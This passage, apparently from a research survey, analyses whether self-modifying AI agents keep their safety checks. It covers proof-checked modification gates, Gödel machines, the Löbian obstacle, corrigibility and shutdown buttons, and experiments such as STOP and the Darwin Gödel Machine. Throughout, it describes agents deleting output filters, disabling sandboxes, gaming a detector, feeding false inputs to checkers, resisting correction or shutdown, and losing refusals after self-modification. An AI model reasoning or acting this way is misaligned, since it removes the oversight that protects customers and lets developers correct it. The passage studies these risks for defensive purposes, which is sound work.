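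This method suits a self-modifying agent well. The agent attaches a proof to each edit it proposes to its program, and the gate in the kernel checks the proof. The agent can find the proof with a language model, a search program or guesswork, since the gate rejects incorrect proofs. The gate can also stay small enough for people to verify it completely, as Anderson requires of a monitor. They have to verify the proof checker, the policy, and the program that works out the condition to be proved.

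In their model of the computer, Necula and Lee assume that the program is separate from the memory it can write to. If a policy let an agent's code write at its own addresses, the code could pass the check and then change into something the proof doesn't cover. The company must either forbid such writes, so that every self-modification goes back through the gate with a new proof, or require proofs that use invariants like Myreen's.

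The method also works only for properties that someone can state exactly. An engineer can define a spending limit or a region of memory in logic, but nobody has a formal definition of misleading a customer. Few proofs come close to showing that a change to weights preserves a safety property, and those few are narrow. One example is Scrivens's verifier for robot controllers, which relied on a Lipschitz constant.

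### What undecidability rules out

Several theorems seem to rule out this approach. The most general is Rice's theorem (1953), which covers any property of what programs compute, rather than how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues prove that it is undecidable in general whether a self-modification is an improvement.

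In *A Formal Framework for On-line Software Version Change* (1996), Deepak Gupta, Pankaj Jalote and Gautam Barua studied changes to programs while they are running. They call a change valid if, within a finite time afterwards, the program reaches a state that the new version could have reached from its own starting point. Suppose a new version of the purchasing program also counts purchases, and divides the total by the count to get an average price. If somebody installs it when the total is 1,500, the count is 0, and the program fails when it tries to divide by 0. The new version could not have reached this state from its own starting point. Gupta, Jalote and Barua proved that validity is undecidable in general.

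Even a valid change can break a safety rule. Suppose the old version recorded $1,500 of purchases as 1,500 under a $2,000 limit, and the new version keeps its total in cents. The new version will read 1,500 as $15 and permit another $1,985 of purchases, so the company may spend $3,485. The change is still valid because the new version can reach a total of 1,500 cents. A proof of safety for a running agent must therefore connect the successor's records with what earlier versions did. Here the invariant would have to include the condition that the recorded total equals the money spent.

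These theorems, like the result about perfect harm checkers, rule out only a procedure that settles every case. Proofs about particular modifications are still possible, such as the one for the changing spending limit. Gupta, Jalote and Barua went on to give sufficient conditions for a valid change.

A gate can also reject any modification it cannot prove safe. How many safe modifications it then rejects depends largely on how the agent writes its proposals. Suppose the agent wants to choose its purchases with a neural network that nobody understands. It may not be feasible to prove that the network never overspends. But if the agent checks every choice against the spending limit, the proof only has to cover that check. An agent that must supply proofs has good reason to write its programs this way.

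### The Gödel machine

In the examples so far, people chose the property to prove. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he first described in 2003, instead looks for proofs that a change to its own program is useful. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with a program that has two parts. One part deals with the outside world and the other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs. They share the computing time.
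2. The machine also has a list of axioms in a formal language. These describe its hardware, its initial program, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility function.
3. The proof searcher systematically tries out ways of deriving theorems from the axioms.
4. It looks for a new piece of code together with a theorem that running this code now has higher expected utility than not running it.
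5. When it finds both, the machine runs the code, which may rewrite any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

The utility function usually adds up future rewards. If $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$ and $T$ is the end of the machine's life, the utility at time $t$ is

$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right],$$

where $E$ is the expected value given the machine's state and environment. The theorem in step 4 compares $u$ with the rewrite and $u$ without it.

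If the machine does not make the rewrite, it keeps searching and might find a better one, and the comparison already includes this possibility. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that waiting for an alternative would have had lower expected utility. The result holds only if the axioms are consistent and correctly describe the machine and its world, and it does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a useful rewrite. Zhang and colleagues observe that developers of practical systems have given up on such proofs and use tests instead.

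Nothing in this design favours safety measures. Suppose the company's agent were a Gödel machine that received one point of reward per completed job, and that it completed 95 jobs a day with the output filter and 100 without it. If it could prove this, and its axioms implied no offsetting loss, it would delete the filter. By Schmidhuber's theorem, the deletion would be optimal according to its utility function.

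The designers could protect the filter through the utility function, for example by subtracting 1,000 points for every action that bypasses it. But the machine might then replace the filter with one whose list of allowed actions includes every action. No action would bypass the new filter, so the penalty would never apply. The penalty would also have to depend on what is on the list.

Designers could instead put the filter in hardware that the machine's program cannot change, and describe this in the axioms. The hardware protects the filter, and the axiom stops the machine from adopting a rewrite on the assumption that it can delete the filter. If the axiom is false and the program can change the filter, the machine still has no proof that damaging the filter would be useful. But a rewrite that the machine had proved useful on other grounds could damage the filter by accident.

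Requiring a proof that each rewrite is safe as well as useful would also help, but this requirement must be outside the machine's control. Otherwise the machine could rewrite itself to remove the requirement after a single proof that doing so was useful and safe in the rule's narrow sense.

### The Löbian obstacle

When a Gödel machine replaces its proof searcher, the benefit may depend on theorems that the new searcher has yet to find. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) analyses a problem that this leads to. An agent tiles if it will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

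An agent might take an action only if it can prove, in some theory $T$, that the action is safe. $T$ might be ordinary arithmetic with some axioms about the agent's surroundings. The agent can install a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory but finds proofs faster. This looks like the easiest successor to approve.

Let $S(a)$ mean that action $a$ is safe, and let $\Box P$ mean that there is a proof of $P$ in $T$. The agent can establish that its successor will do $a$ only if $\Box S(a)$. To approve the successor, it has to conclude that whatever the successor does will be safe. So for actions that it has not examined, it needs to prove in $T$ that

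$$\Box S(a) \rightarrow S(a).$$

This seems harmless, since it only means that if there is a proof that $a$ is safe, then $a$ is safe. But Löb's theorem, from 1955, severely limits when a theory can prove such a statement:

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

Here $T \vdash P$ means that one can prove $P$ in $T$. The theorem holds for any theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list.

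By Löb's theorem, if a theory $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$, where $\Box P$ means that $T$ proves $P$, then $T$ proves $P$. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent, computably axiomatized theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$, and let $T'$ be $T$ with the added axiom "not $P$". Then $T'$ proves that $T$ has no proof of $P$, and therefore that adding "not $P$" to $T$ cannot cause a contradiction. So $T'$ proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. Since adding "not $P$" to $T$ leads to a contradiction, $T$ proves $P$.

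The agent can therefore prove $\Box S(a) \rightarrow S(a)$ only for actions it can already prove safe. If it could prove this statement for every action, it could prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. The agent could try to prove each of the successor's possible actions safe in advance, but a successor is useful largely because it will handle situations its predecessor has not worked through.

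The obstacle arises only for proofs the agent has not yet seen. If the successor gives the agent a complete proof of $S(a)$, the agent can check it line by line and derive $S(a)$ in $T$ without assuming that everything provable in $T$ is true.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus axioms that everything provable in $T_n$ is true. An agent using $T_{100}$ can approve a successor using $T_{99}$, since $T_{100}$ contains the axioms the agent needs to trust proofs in $T_{99}$. That successor can approve one using $T_{98}$, and so on.

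The chain ends at $T_0$. With a new successor every day, a line of agents that started at $T_{100}$ could approve no more successors after 100 days. The designers could start at $T_{1,000,000}$, which would last for more than 2,700 years, so the limit may matter less in practice than in theory. A more lasting problem is that no agent can approve a successor that reasons in a theory as strong as its own, let alone a stronger one.

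Parametric polymorphism avoids the countdown by leaving the level unspecified. One way to set it up is to add a symbol $\kappa$ to arithmetic, which stands for some whole number that the theory does not specify. For every formula $\varphi$, the theory $T$ then has the axiom

$$\big(\kappa > 0 \;\wedge\; \Box\varphi(\kappa)\big) \rightarrow \varphi(\kappa-1).$$

If there is a proof of a statement about $\kappa$, the agent may assume the same statement about $\kappa-1$. This principle is slightly weaker than the one Löb's theorem rules out.

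The theory $T$ is sound whatever number $\kappa$ stands for, by induction on that number. When $\kappa$ is 0, the new axioms have no effect. If every theorem of $T$ is true when $\kappa$ is $n$, then the new axioms are true when $\kappa$ is $n+1$, because they only assert those theorems for $n$.

Now suppose the agent acts only if it can prove that no harm will follow within the next $\kappa$ steps, and its successor uses the same rule. If $\kappa$ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If it is greater, the agent can conclude from the axiom that the successor's actions will cause no harm for $\kappa-1$ steps after the successor takes over. The agent proves directly that installing the successor is harmless, which covers the remaining step. The agent can therefore approve a successor that uses exactly the same theory, and that successor can approve its own successor in the same way.

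The method works only for some goals. The argument holds for "no harm within $\kappa$ steps" because that goal is trivially true when $\kappa$ is 0, but it fails for "the agent will finish the job within $\kappa$ steps", which is not. The method therefore suits safety properties in Schneider's sense, where every violation becomes visible after finitely many steps, but not guarantees that something will eventually happen.

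Relaxing the restriction carelessly leads to a different failure. In *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares describe the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off an important task because it has proved that its successor will do it. Each successor reasons the same way, so the task never gets done. They show that, in their model, naive approaches lead either to this paradox or to the Löbian obstacle.

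Fallenstein, Soares and Ramana Kumar also studied model polymorphism, which replaces the number $\kappa$ with an unspecified level in a hierarchy of mathematical universes. Each level contains a model of the reasoning at the level below, so an agent reasoning one level above its successor can show that the successor's theorems are true. Since the proofs don't specify a level, every generation can follow the same rule. In 2015, Fallenstein and Kumar showed how to implement this in HOL4, a program for machine-checked proofs. They had to assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove they exist.

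The work was also difficult in practice, as Kumar describes in an interview, Creighton (2019), *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*. His team tried to prove a theorem about several steps of self-reflection for an agent in Botworld, a toy environment, and found this a massive undertaking. They built much of the groundwork and learned more about what the proof and a prototype agent would require, but they did not produce a finished agent.

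An agent that reasons with probabilities might not need proofs about its successor's proofs, though it would give up the certainty of a proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to such agents, although he did not show that they tile. The paper sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

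Bukatin thinks MIRI's researchers paid too much attention to the Löbian obstacle. He argues that formal proofs are never completely reliable, because the formal model may not fit reality, people make mistakes in applying it, and the proof checker may have faults. He would treat Löb's theorem as one more source of doubt and rely on testing and redundancy as well as proofs. This is sensible advice for an engineer willing to assume that $T$ is sound, but it does not help an agent that acts only on proofs, because that agent cannot approve the successor however small the doubt is.

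### Filters, votes and successors that approve changes

The company can avoid the obstacle if it wants a guarantee only about its output filter. It needs to prove that only actions on the list take effect, whatever the successor proposes. As with the traffic-light shield, the proof covers every possible output, so it doesn't depend on the successor's theory or goals. The proof does require that every action go through the filter and that no successor can change the filter, but these are facts about the kernel.

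The company can prove some properties of a redundant system, such as that three checkers examine each action or that the counter requires two "safe" votes. Proving that the checkers miss different actions would require a theory of how they judge, which nobody has for language models. The company could therefore prove that every modification preserves the two-out-of-three vote while the miss rate rose from 0.03% to 1%.

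Proof checkers seem well suited to redundancy. They are small and fast, so a company could have two teams each write one and require both checkers to accept a proof. An agent that submitted thousands of proofs might stumble on a fault in one checker, but to get an invalid proof accepted, it would need one that exploited faults in both. The checkers would still share the same safety policy, so a mistake in the policy would be a common-mode failure.

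The Löbian obstacle returns if a successor takes over approving modifications. To prove that the successor will approve only safe changes, an agent has to show that the proofs the successor will accept have true conclusions. If the gate stays in the kernel, no agent has to prove this. People assume that $T$ is sound, verify the checker once, and use it to check each proof as it arrives. They cannot prove the soundness of $T$ within $T$ either, but for a theory such as ordinary arithmetic, soundness is a much safer assumption than most of the others in the system.

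An agent could even replace the gate, for example with a faster checker, if it proved that the new checker will accept nothing that the current one would reject. It would not need to prove that the new checker will accept only safe modifications. The required claim is about two programs and does not depend on whether the theorems of $T$ are true. If every replacement has to meet this condition and $T$ is sound, no later gate will be more permissive than the original. But no successor could then adopt new axioms to get more modifications accepted, so people would have to make such changes from outside.

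## Whether a self-modifying agent has reason to keep its checks

A gate in a protected kernel works whatever the agent's goals are, but a kernel rarely contains every check. The agent may be able to edit or bypass the others, so it matters whether it has its own reason to keep them. Most theory on this question treats an agent as a program that chooses actions to maximise a utility function. Language-model agents fit this description only loosely, so the results are a better guide to what an agent has reason to do than to what current agents will do.

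### Protecting a goal and protecting a check

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Suppose the company's agent scores one point per completed job and considers an edit that would make it score points for tidy code instead. The agent judges the edit by its current scoring, and rejects it because its successor would complete fewer jobs. For similar reasons, Omohundro expected systems to guard against corruption of whatever measures their utility.

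Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He also allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change their utility functions. For example, an agent vulnerable to blackmail might add a huge penalty for paying a blackmailer. If potential blackmailers know about the change, they may leave the agent alone, and it will then do better even by its original utility function.

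This reasoning implies that an agent has reason to keep checks that serve its goal, such as a gate that rejects edits to its utility function. It does not apply to a check that lies outside the utility function, such as the output filter that a Gödel machine might delete to complete more jobs.

### Three ways to value the future

Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its current goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out what happens if it does not, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action and can also choose its next policy or utility function. The policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, so the total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

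They compare three kinds of agent, which value a choice at step $t$ as follows:

$$\text{hedonistic:}\quad E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{ignorant:}\quad E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{realistic:}\quad E_{\pi_{t+1},\,\pi_{t+2},\ldots}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

Here $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, $u_t$ is the agent's current utility function, and $u_{k+1}$ is the one it will have after step $k$. The subscript on $E$ shows which policy the agent uses to predict its later actions. The hedonistic and ignorant agents assume they will keep following their current policy $\pi$, while the realistic agent takes into account that its successors will follow the policies it installs.

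Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and can use a bug to replace its utility function. A hedonistic agent installs a function that always returns 1, which gives it maximum utility whatever happens on the board. They prove that this choice is optimal by the agent's own way of valuing the future. An ignorant agent predicts that it will play the same moves after any modification, so it is indifferent to modifications and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent predicts that a successor with constant utility would have no reason to win. The agent's current function assigns value to winning, so the agent keeps it.

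They also prove a general result for the realistic agent. If its original policy $\pi_1$ is optimal, then at every later step the policy $\pi_t$ that it has installed satisfies

$$Q(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q(h\,\pi_1(h)),$$

where $Q(ha)$ is the value of action $a$ after history $h$, by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose that the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so installing this successor has a lower expected value than continuing with the original policy. An optimal agent therefore does not install it. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already argued that agents will not choose to change their utility functions under some usual assumptions. Everitt and colleagues strengthened this by showing that every optimal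 policy makes only harmless changes, where the earlier result established only that some optimal policy makes none.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must begin with a perfectly optimal policy and know exactly what each modification will install. Its utility and its beliefs about the world must not depend on the modifications. The result covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a successor may contain bad instructions for situations that should never arise.

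"Harmless" here means harmless by the original utility function, so removing the output filter is harmless if that function assigns no value to the filter. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem with exploration. Designers may make an agent occasionally try actions that look inferior, so that it can discover mistakes in its beliefs. Exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. In both cases, the designers add a restriction because they do not fully trust the agent's judgement, but the agent uses that same judgement to decide whether to keep the restriction.

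An agent can also keep its utility function and falsify the information that goes into it. Ring and Orseau studied this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) using a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent control its own inputs. The box undermined the utility functions of agents that seek reward, a goal or correct predictions, but not that of an agent that seeks knowledge. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the knowledge-seeking agent gets more utility from histories it considered improbable. It has little to gain from inputs it wrote itself, because it already knows what they will be.

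Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, so the agent can in effect die. But their delusion box is more relevant to the company's checkers. If the agent earns reward whenever the checkers approve an action, it may gain by controlling what they receive, without editing the checkers or its goal. Everitt and colleagues say their theorem does not rule this out.

### A check that costs one unit

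A realistic agent keeps a check if the check is worth more to it than it costs. Suppose that a check costs $c = 1$ unit of utility per step, perhaps in delay, and prevents an expected loss of $L$ units per step by the agent's own utility function. Over an unlimited future, keeping the check instead of removing it changes the agent's expected utility by

$$\frac{L-c}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent loses 10 units by keeping the check if $L = 0.5$ and gains 40 if $L = 3$, so it keeps the check only in the second case.

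Two identical checkers can fall on different sides of this threshold. Suppose that the agent would lose 3.6 units per step to unsafe actions without any checks, and that each checker independently catches five-sixths of those actions. The first checker prevents a loss of 3 units, leaving 0.6. The second prevents five-sixths of that, or 0.5, so the agent would keep one checker and remove the other. If the two tended to miss the same actions, the second would prevent even less.

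This decision is right by the agent's own figures, but the company may want the extra checker because it doubts those figures. If the true loss without checks were 36 units instead of 3.6, the extra checker would prevent a loss of 5 and easily be worth keeping. An agent that underestimates the danger also underestimates the value of the checker meant to guard against that error. An agent can also undervalue its checkers as it becomes more capable. If it comes to believe that it makes 70% fewer unsafe choices, the value it puts on the remaining checker falls from 3 to 0.9, and it removes that one too.

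Now suppose that a check prevents a total loss of 3 units per step, but only 0.5 of this counts in the agent's utility. The other 2.5 falls on customers, for example when the agent sends their details to the wrong people. The agent removes the check because doing so saves it 1 unit and loses it only 0.5. Over 1,000 steps, ignoring discounting, the agent gains 500 units and the customers lose 2,500. The agent can do this without being hostile or mistaken about any fact.

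The designers could add the customers' losses to the utility function with some weight $w$. The agent would then keep the check if

$$0.5 + 2.5w > 1,$$

which means that $w$ must be above 0.2. This works for losses that the designers have thought of and can measure. However, people need independent checks most for harms that the utility function omits, and an agent has least reason to keep a check against those.

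### Agents that make small mistakes

Even when a check is worth keeping by the agent's own utility, an imperfect agent may not keep it. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped the assumption that the agent always chooses the best action. They call an agent an $\epsilon$-optimiser if its choice is worth at most $\epsilon$ less than the best available one. They prove that if a self-modifying agent meets this condition at the start, its expected loss at step $t$, counted from that step onwards, is at most

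$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The proof relies on the agent discounting the future. A loss of $\delta$ that begins at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start. The agent's total loss as seen from the start is at most $\epsilon$, so $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. It also cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, the maximum possible utility. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the result of Everitt and colleagues.

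Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, so the agent may lose 0.1 out of a possible 100. The limit on its later loss is 0.27 at step 100, about 10 at step 459, and 100 by about step 690, when the agent may have become useless by its original standard. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit, so a better proof could not remove the problem.

An agent that values a check may still adopt a policy that later removes it. Suppose the check is worth 0.2 per step, or 20 in total from any step onwards. When the agent evaluates its plans at step 1, deleting the check at step 690 lowers a plan's value by only about 0.02, well within the agent's tolerance of 0.1.

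The theorem requires the agent to be nearly optimal only at the start. If each successor were also an $\epsilon$-optimiser when it took over, its loss would never exceed $\epsilon$. This is a reason to test every successor instead of relying on the original agent's judgement. But to apply the condition exactly, the tester would need to know the value of the best possible action, which nobody knows for a complicated job.

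Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong information. If the utility function is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ per step, the loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If beliefs about the next observation are wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}.$$

Neither loss grows with time, and the same limits apply to agents that cannot modify themselves. Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous for agents of this kind.

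But a constant loss is not necessarily small. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and errors of 0.01, an agent can lose at most 2 out of 100 if its utility function is wrong and at most 99.5 out of 100 if its beliefs are wrong. The true worst case for wrong beliefs is at least half that limit, so some such agents lose about half of everything they could have achieved. The model also includes no way for people to correct the agent, so it cannot show what an agent loses by removing one. All these results concern the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly.

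### Utility now and learning later

A modification can also raise an agent's score while making it harder for the agent to learn from its mistakes. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will immediately increase its utility. The paper measures a model family's flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

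A checker might reduce each action to a single number and use the sign of a polynomial to label it "safe" or "unsafe". Polynomials of degree $d$ can label $d+1$ different points in any way. With 20 labelled examples, a checker that raises the degree to 19 can therefore get all of them right, even if the labels came from coin tosses. Its perfect record on those examples is then no evidence that it will label the next action correctly.

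Let $\mathcal{H}_{\text{reach}}$ contain every family of models that the agent could reach by modifying itself. Wang and colleagues prove that the agent can still learn reliably from a finite number of examples, whatever distribution they come from, if and only if

$$\sup_{H \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{reach}}} \mathrm{VC}(H) < \infty.$$

A single sample size is enough for every family the agent can reach if and only if there is a cap. The proofs also show that a utility function that rewards a good fit and gives even a slight bonus for flexibility can lead the agent to exceed every cap, because each step raises its utility. They assume that the examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution, and that only one part of the agent changes at a time.

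The literal condition is not very informative in practice, because any agent on a computer of fixed size has a finite cap. The size of the cap relative to the amount of data matters more. The theorem also concerns a guarantee for every possible distribution. Losing that guarantee does not always mean losing the ability to learn, since large neural networks often do well on new examples even though they are flexible enough to memorise their training data.

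As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose two gates. A modification must lower the error on a separate validation set by more than $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$, and the new model must belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most $K$. Here $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having and $\varepsilon_V$ allows for chance. Up to a constant factor,

$$\varepsilon_V = \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

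where $n$ is the number of validation examples and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. With high probability, every accepted modification then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$.

These gates can be very strict. If $K = 100$, $n = 10{,}000$, $\delta = 5\%$ and the constant is 1, each modification has to lower the measured error by more than 20 percentage points, so the gates can accept at most four modifications in total. An agent would often raise its immediate utility by removing the gates, which gives it a reason to do so even though they protect its future performance.

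Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, apply the idea to human correction. They describe an agent that learns from both task reward and human corrections, and whose edits to itself gradually reduce the weight it gives the corrections. If each edit halved that weight, a correction would have about a thousandth of its original effect after ten edits. The agent would still receive and process corrections, but its behaviour would hardly change.

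Wang and colleagues call this structural incorrigibility, because it can occur even when the agent has no motive to resist correction. They add that an agent may have such a motive when corrections lower its expected utility. Their evidence is a theoretical framework and a small synthetic study, and they do not claim to have shown the effect in deployed systems. Still, this evidence suggests that the company should test both whether the agent accepts corrections and whether they change its later behaviour.

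### Successors with a shutdown button

A shutdown button is a check that can block all of an agent's actions at once. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong studied how to make an agent cooperate with such a button. They wanted an agent that shuts down when people press the button, has no incentive to cause or prevent the press, and passes this behaviour on to its successors and any other systems it builds. None of the utility functions they examined met all of these requirements.

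It is difficult to give a self-modifying agent a reason to keep its checks. Suppose an agent scores one point per job and can build a successor that will complete 100 jobs. If the successor has a shutdown button, there is a 5% chance that somebody presses it before the work begins, so the expected score is 95. Without the button the expected score is 100, so an agent that maximizes its expected score leaves the button out.

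The designers could compensate the agent by crediting it with 100 points whenever somebody presses the button. The expected score is then 100 with or without the button, so the agent is indifferent. But if building the button into the successor lowers the score by one point, the agent leaves it out again. To make up for that point, the designers would have to raise the credit to 120, since $0.95 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 120 = 101$. The agent would then score more if somebody pressed the button than if nobody did, which gives it a reason to provoke a shutdown.

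Everitt and colleagues find the same difficulty with the realistic agent, which will resist if its designers specified its utility function incorrectly and want to change it. Even an agent that is supposed to learn its utility function gradually may modify itself to stop learning, because it judges later versions of the function by the current one. Judging changes this way stops a realistic agent from corrupting its goal by accident, but it also makes the goal hard for people to correct.

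The company can put the shutdown button in a protected kernel, so that a successor on the same computer cannot remove it. This does not cover a successor that the agent starts on a rented computer, so the kernel also has to control where the agent can run new programs and which accounts it can use.

### Agents that may not want to improve themselves

All of these arguments assume that the agent is willing to create successors. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable agent may have good reason not to, because a more capable successor might pursue goals that conflict with its own. People worry about more capable AI systems for the same reason. Salib uses words like "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.

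Copying the goal into the successor would not necessarily solve this. If an agent's goal is to maximise the number of paper clips it makes itself, a copy with the same goal would count only its own, so the two would compete for metal. Even if both shared one objective, training could still produce a successor with different priorities. Salib imagines an agent that training rewarded for making paper clips but that came to value bending metal. If its successor found that casting was more efficient, it might come to value casting instead. The original agent would then consider the successor a failure, even though it made more paper clips.

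A trained system may learn a goal that only correlates with the one its developers rewarded. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI system learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, although half were useless. An agent cannot simply copy a learned goal like this into its successor, because the goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret.

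Salib then considers all six orders in which AI systems could acquire three abilities. He thinks the most likely order is recognising the risk from a successor, then improving themselves, then making a successor share their goals, because most people can understand the risk, few can improve an AI system, and nobody has solved the alignment problem. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human-level ability, at least if the AI systems get to decide. He thinks they might cooperate to prevent further improvement, for example by showing each other their code.

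Salib and Everitt's group disagree mainly about whether an agent can know exactly which policy it is installing. Everitt's group assumes that its "realistic agent" knows this and can therefore choose a successor that serves its goals. Salib denies that an agent built from a large neural network could know it. His view seems more plausible for retraining, where nobody can reliably predict what a new set of weights will do. It is much less convincing for an edit to a prompt or a few lines of code, which the agent can read and test.

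Salib's argument is about what a goal-directed agent would choose, so agents such as Ouroboros and the Infinity Machine, which already modify themselves regularly, do not refute it. He sets aside systems that have no model of their own goals, and he acknowledges that selection from outside could produce improvement without any reasoning about goals. An agent's developers may also instruct it to make changes, and a development process can produce successors whether or not the agent would choose them.

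If Salib is right, an agent has a reason of its own to keep some checks. A modification gate that detects successors with different goals could prevent a large loss of utility for the agent, so the agent should be willing to accept the gate's drawbacks. It might also add independent tests, since it would have as much trouble as people do predicting what a new network will do.

But the agent would want the gate to preserve its own goals, which may not be the company's. If the company tried to replace it with a safer version, the agent would have the same reason to oppose that version as any other successor. Salib himself suggests that AI systems might obstruct human research to prevent the development of better models. A gate that the agent helped design could therefore reject the corrections the company most wants to make.

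His argument also gives the agent little reason to keep the company's filter. The agent can predict fairly well what the same model will do without the filter, because deleting it does not retrain the agent or create a more capable rival with unknown goals. An agent could therefore refuse every risky improvement to its weights and still remove each check that hinders it more than it helps.

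## What experiments on self-modifying systems have measured

Only experiments can show how often self-modifying systems lose their checks. In an early one, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), a program called an improver prompts a language model for better versions of other programs and keeps the best. The improver can also rewrite its own code this way, but the model's weights stay fixed.

The developers gave the improver a sandbox, a restricted environment for running generated code. The setting that switched the sandbox on was in the code that the model rewrote, so the model could change this output limit. They generated 10,000 rewrites each with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and searched the text for signs that the new program would run code outside the sandbox. They found such signs in 0.42% of GPT-4's rewrites and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. With a written warning against changing the setting, the rates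 were 0.46% and 0.17%, small increases that could easily be due to chance. The models' comments usually gave efficiency as the reason for running code outside the sandbox.

All 10,000 rewrites started from the same program, so the experiment did not follow a chain of successive rewrites. If every later rewrite had the same independent 0.42% chance of dropping the sandbox, a chain would have about even odds of losing it within 165 rewrites. Selection could make this happen sooner. When the developers did not strictly enforce limits on how often a program could call the model, most early programs stayed within the limits, but those that exceeded them scored better, so the improver selected those.

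### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, followed the successors of one coding agent, generating 80 modified versions in a run. An agent could change its Python code, including its tools and workflow, but not its language model or the procedure that chose which version to modify next. A new version was kept in an archive if it compiled and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

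The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the system without some of its parts. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon slowed. When each modification had to start from the latest version instead of any version in the archive, one bad change made later improvement harder.

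The researchers did not remove the safeguards in the same way. They ran every agent in an isolated sandbox with a time limit and monitored its performance and code changes. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. But because the sandbox was always on and the tasks were ordinary programming problems, the experiment does not show how much the sandbox contributed to that result.

In another trial, researchers tried to use the self-modifying system to reduce false tool reports, in which an agent claims to have used a tool when it has not. A detector counted these reports. The system optimised the detector's score instead of accurate reporting, so a better score no longer meant fewer false reports.

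### Safe behaviour before and after self-modification

Self-modification may also make the agent itself less safe, whatever happens to the checks around it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* for changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow. They measured how the agents responded to harmful requests and risky situations. The tests included no redundant checkers or output filters, and the agents could not edit the programs that evaluated them.

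| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, smaller coding model | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, larger coding model | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Weights | SEAgent | Unsafe completions of computer tasks | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
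| Memory | SE-Agent | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Tools | Agents using eight models | Unsafe results when reusing their own tools | No baseline | 65.5% |
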